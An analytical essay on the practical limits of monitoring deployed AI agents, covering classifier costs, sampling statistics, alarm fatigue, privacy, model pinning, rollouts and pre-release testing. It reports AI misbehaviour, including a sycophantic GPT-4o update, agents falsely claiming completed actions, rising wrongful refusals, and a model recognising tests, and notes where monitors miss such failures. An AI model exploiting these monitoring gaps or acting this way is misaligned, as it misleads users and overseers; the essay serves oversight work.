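In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that full monitoring is too expensive for most companies. Their example is a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. They say it would be impractical for the bank to store and process records of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Their claim is plausible, but they give no cost figures to support it.

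Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the light check flagged. As a hypothetical example, if the light check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of traffic for a check that would add 23% if run on everything, the total added cost is 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or 0.96%. The drawback is that anything the light check misses never reaches the expensive one.

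*You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), published by the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes a system that scans finished sessions for loops, high costs and tool errors, and sends only the unusual ones to people. It should catch needless tool use but may miss confabulation, because an agent that invents a result without calling the tool may have a short, cheap session with no errors. Operators therefore also need to review some sessions at random.

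Random samples can take a long time to show a change. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where some systems log only one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose agents did 100,000 tasks a day would review 100 of them. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 runs from before the change and another 3,800 from after it, so the company would need 38 days of reviews after the change. To keep costs down, they recommend heavier monitoring where mistakes matter most, such as loan checks, and less for an agent that summarises meetings. Reviewing a larger share of the loan checks would also reveal a change in them sooner.

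Investigating alarms also takes staff time. Abnormal AI, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. The survey found that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for an agent. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that false positives were among the obstacles respondents cited most, and that just over half usually needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly. The four-hour figure covers all anomalies, including those in human behaviour.

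A vendor has an interest in showing that its customers need help, and the answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% called their baselining mostly or fully operational, but Help Net Security reports that only about half kept baselines for agents. The four-hour figure is still useful for a rough estimate. If a company has 50 agents and tests six independent indicators on each every week at the 5% level, it will get about 15 false alarms a week. At four hours each, they would take 60 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works in a week.

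### Privacy and divided records

Privacy rules limit what monitoring can find. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying sessions, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked these against internal data where possible. Their system also hides any group of actions that comes from too few customers, so they could miss a fault that affects only a few.

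The records are also split between companies. When a business builds an agent on Anthropic's API, Anthropic receives each request but has no reliable way to link requests into a session. It could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real or simulated. The business can follow the whole session and check its own database, but it doesn't know what Anthropic has changed.

Suppose an AI support agent says it has cancelled an order that is still open. The business can discover the error by checking the order, but the model provider sees a normal-looking reply. If agents at 200 businesses started making the same false claim on the day of a model update, the provider would be best placed to notice the pattern, but only if the businesses reported the errors. Rao and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to share such reports and that privacy commitments to customers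 can prevent them from doing so.

Outsiders have even less access because OpenAI does not publish the model's full reasoning, which Williams and colleagues' judges read to identify several kinds of false claim. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the judges in a test on public conversations, the average error for these behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

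### What each operating practice would catch

The simplest precaution is to pin the model, which means requesting one fixed version instead of the newest. This prevents silent updates like those that changed GPT-4's replies in 2023, but it doesn't prevent changes to the harness, the software around the model. All three Claude Code faults in spring 2026 came from the harness, so users would have needed to pin the version of Claude Code too. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a company with its own harness and a pinned model would have avoided all three. Pinning only delays the problem. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions*, a new leading model arrives every six to eight weeks, and an old version may lack fixes that a newer one has.

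In the same article, the security director Pierguido Iezzi recommends a dated log of every approved change to models, prompts and training. If behaviour changes without a matching entry in the log, somebody should investigate. Anthropic's postmortem is good evidence for keeping dates, because the dates showed that three separate faults had caused what users experienced as one decline. But operators can log only the changes they know about, and Anthropic's public changelog for 16 April did not mention the limit on text between tool calls. Iezzi says he has not tested his approach on a live system under attack.

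In a gradual rollout, an operator gives the new version to a random share of users and compares it with the old one over the same days. The two groups get similar work, so a difference between them probably comes from the update. Cursor used such a test to measure improvements in Composer. But the sycophantic version did better in OpenAI's test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update because the test measured approval. An operator can detect only changes in what they measure, and the method needs a lot of traffic. If an agent does 200 tasks a day and the new version gets 5% of them, it would take more than a year to collect the 3,800 runs needed to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%.

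Iezzi also suggests setting a new baseline after each accepted update. On its own, this can hide a series of small changes. Suppose six updates each add half a percentage point to a 2% rate of wrongful refusals, bringing it to 5%. Detecting one such increase would take about 13,800 runs per version, but detecting the total increase by comparing the first version with the last would take fewer than 600. Operators can make that comparison only if they have kept the original tasks and results, and kept them private so the answers don't leak.

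Those tasks should come from real work. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 labelled about 99% or more of the runs from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but tasks taken from real work reduce the risk that it will. The case for keeping old tasks rests mostly on this reasoning, since none of these studies followed an operator that kept them for years.

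User reports have the best record of finding changes that nobody was looking for. Users noticed Claude Code's decline before Anthropic's tests did, and complaints about an overfamiliar ChatGPT led OpenAI to discover the goblin habit. But reports seldom identify the cause, and they are a biased sample. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Users also can't report a false claim that they believe, so confabulation is probably the failure they miss most often. Reports are much more useful with the session transcript attached. Cherny could link a user's complaint about invented details to turns in which the model had not reasoned only because he had the transcripts.

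### Testing before release or watching afterwards

People disagree about whether testing or monitoring needs more effort, though few would give up either. Anthropic argues that no test before release can fully describe an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on the model, the product and the user together. For example, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Rao and colleagues also say that controlled tests can't account for the conditions of real use. The Claude Code caching bug supports this view, since it passed every check before release and appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

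The case for more testing is that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. Srikumar and Nguyen, who favour monitoring, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000 in a sample of one million, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Monitoring may also take too long to reveal very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages, so it still has testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

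Others would rather restrict what agents can do, for example by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live systems. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that somebody has predicted. This is only partly true, because an agent with no means of deleting records can't delete them even for a reason nobody foresaw. But restrictions can't stop an agent from inventing a result or asking a needless question, because both require only text.

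Testing and restrictions should therefore come first for rare or irreversible actions. The changes described here deserve more monitoring than they get, because most were frequent, could be reversed and were missed by tests before release.

Deployment simulation combines the two approaches by using records of past work to test the next model, but only companies with those records can run it well. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They could still predict which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They have not tested whether public records would work for agents.
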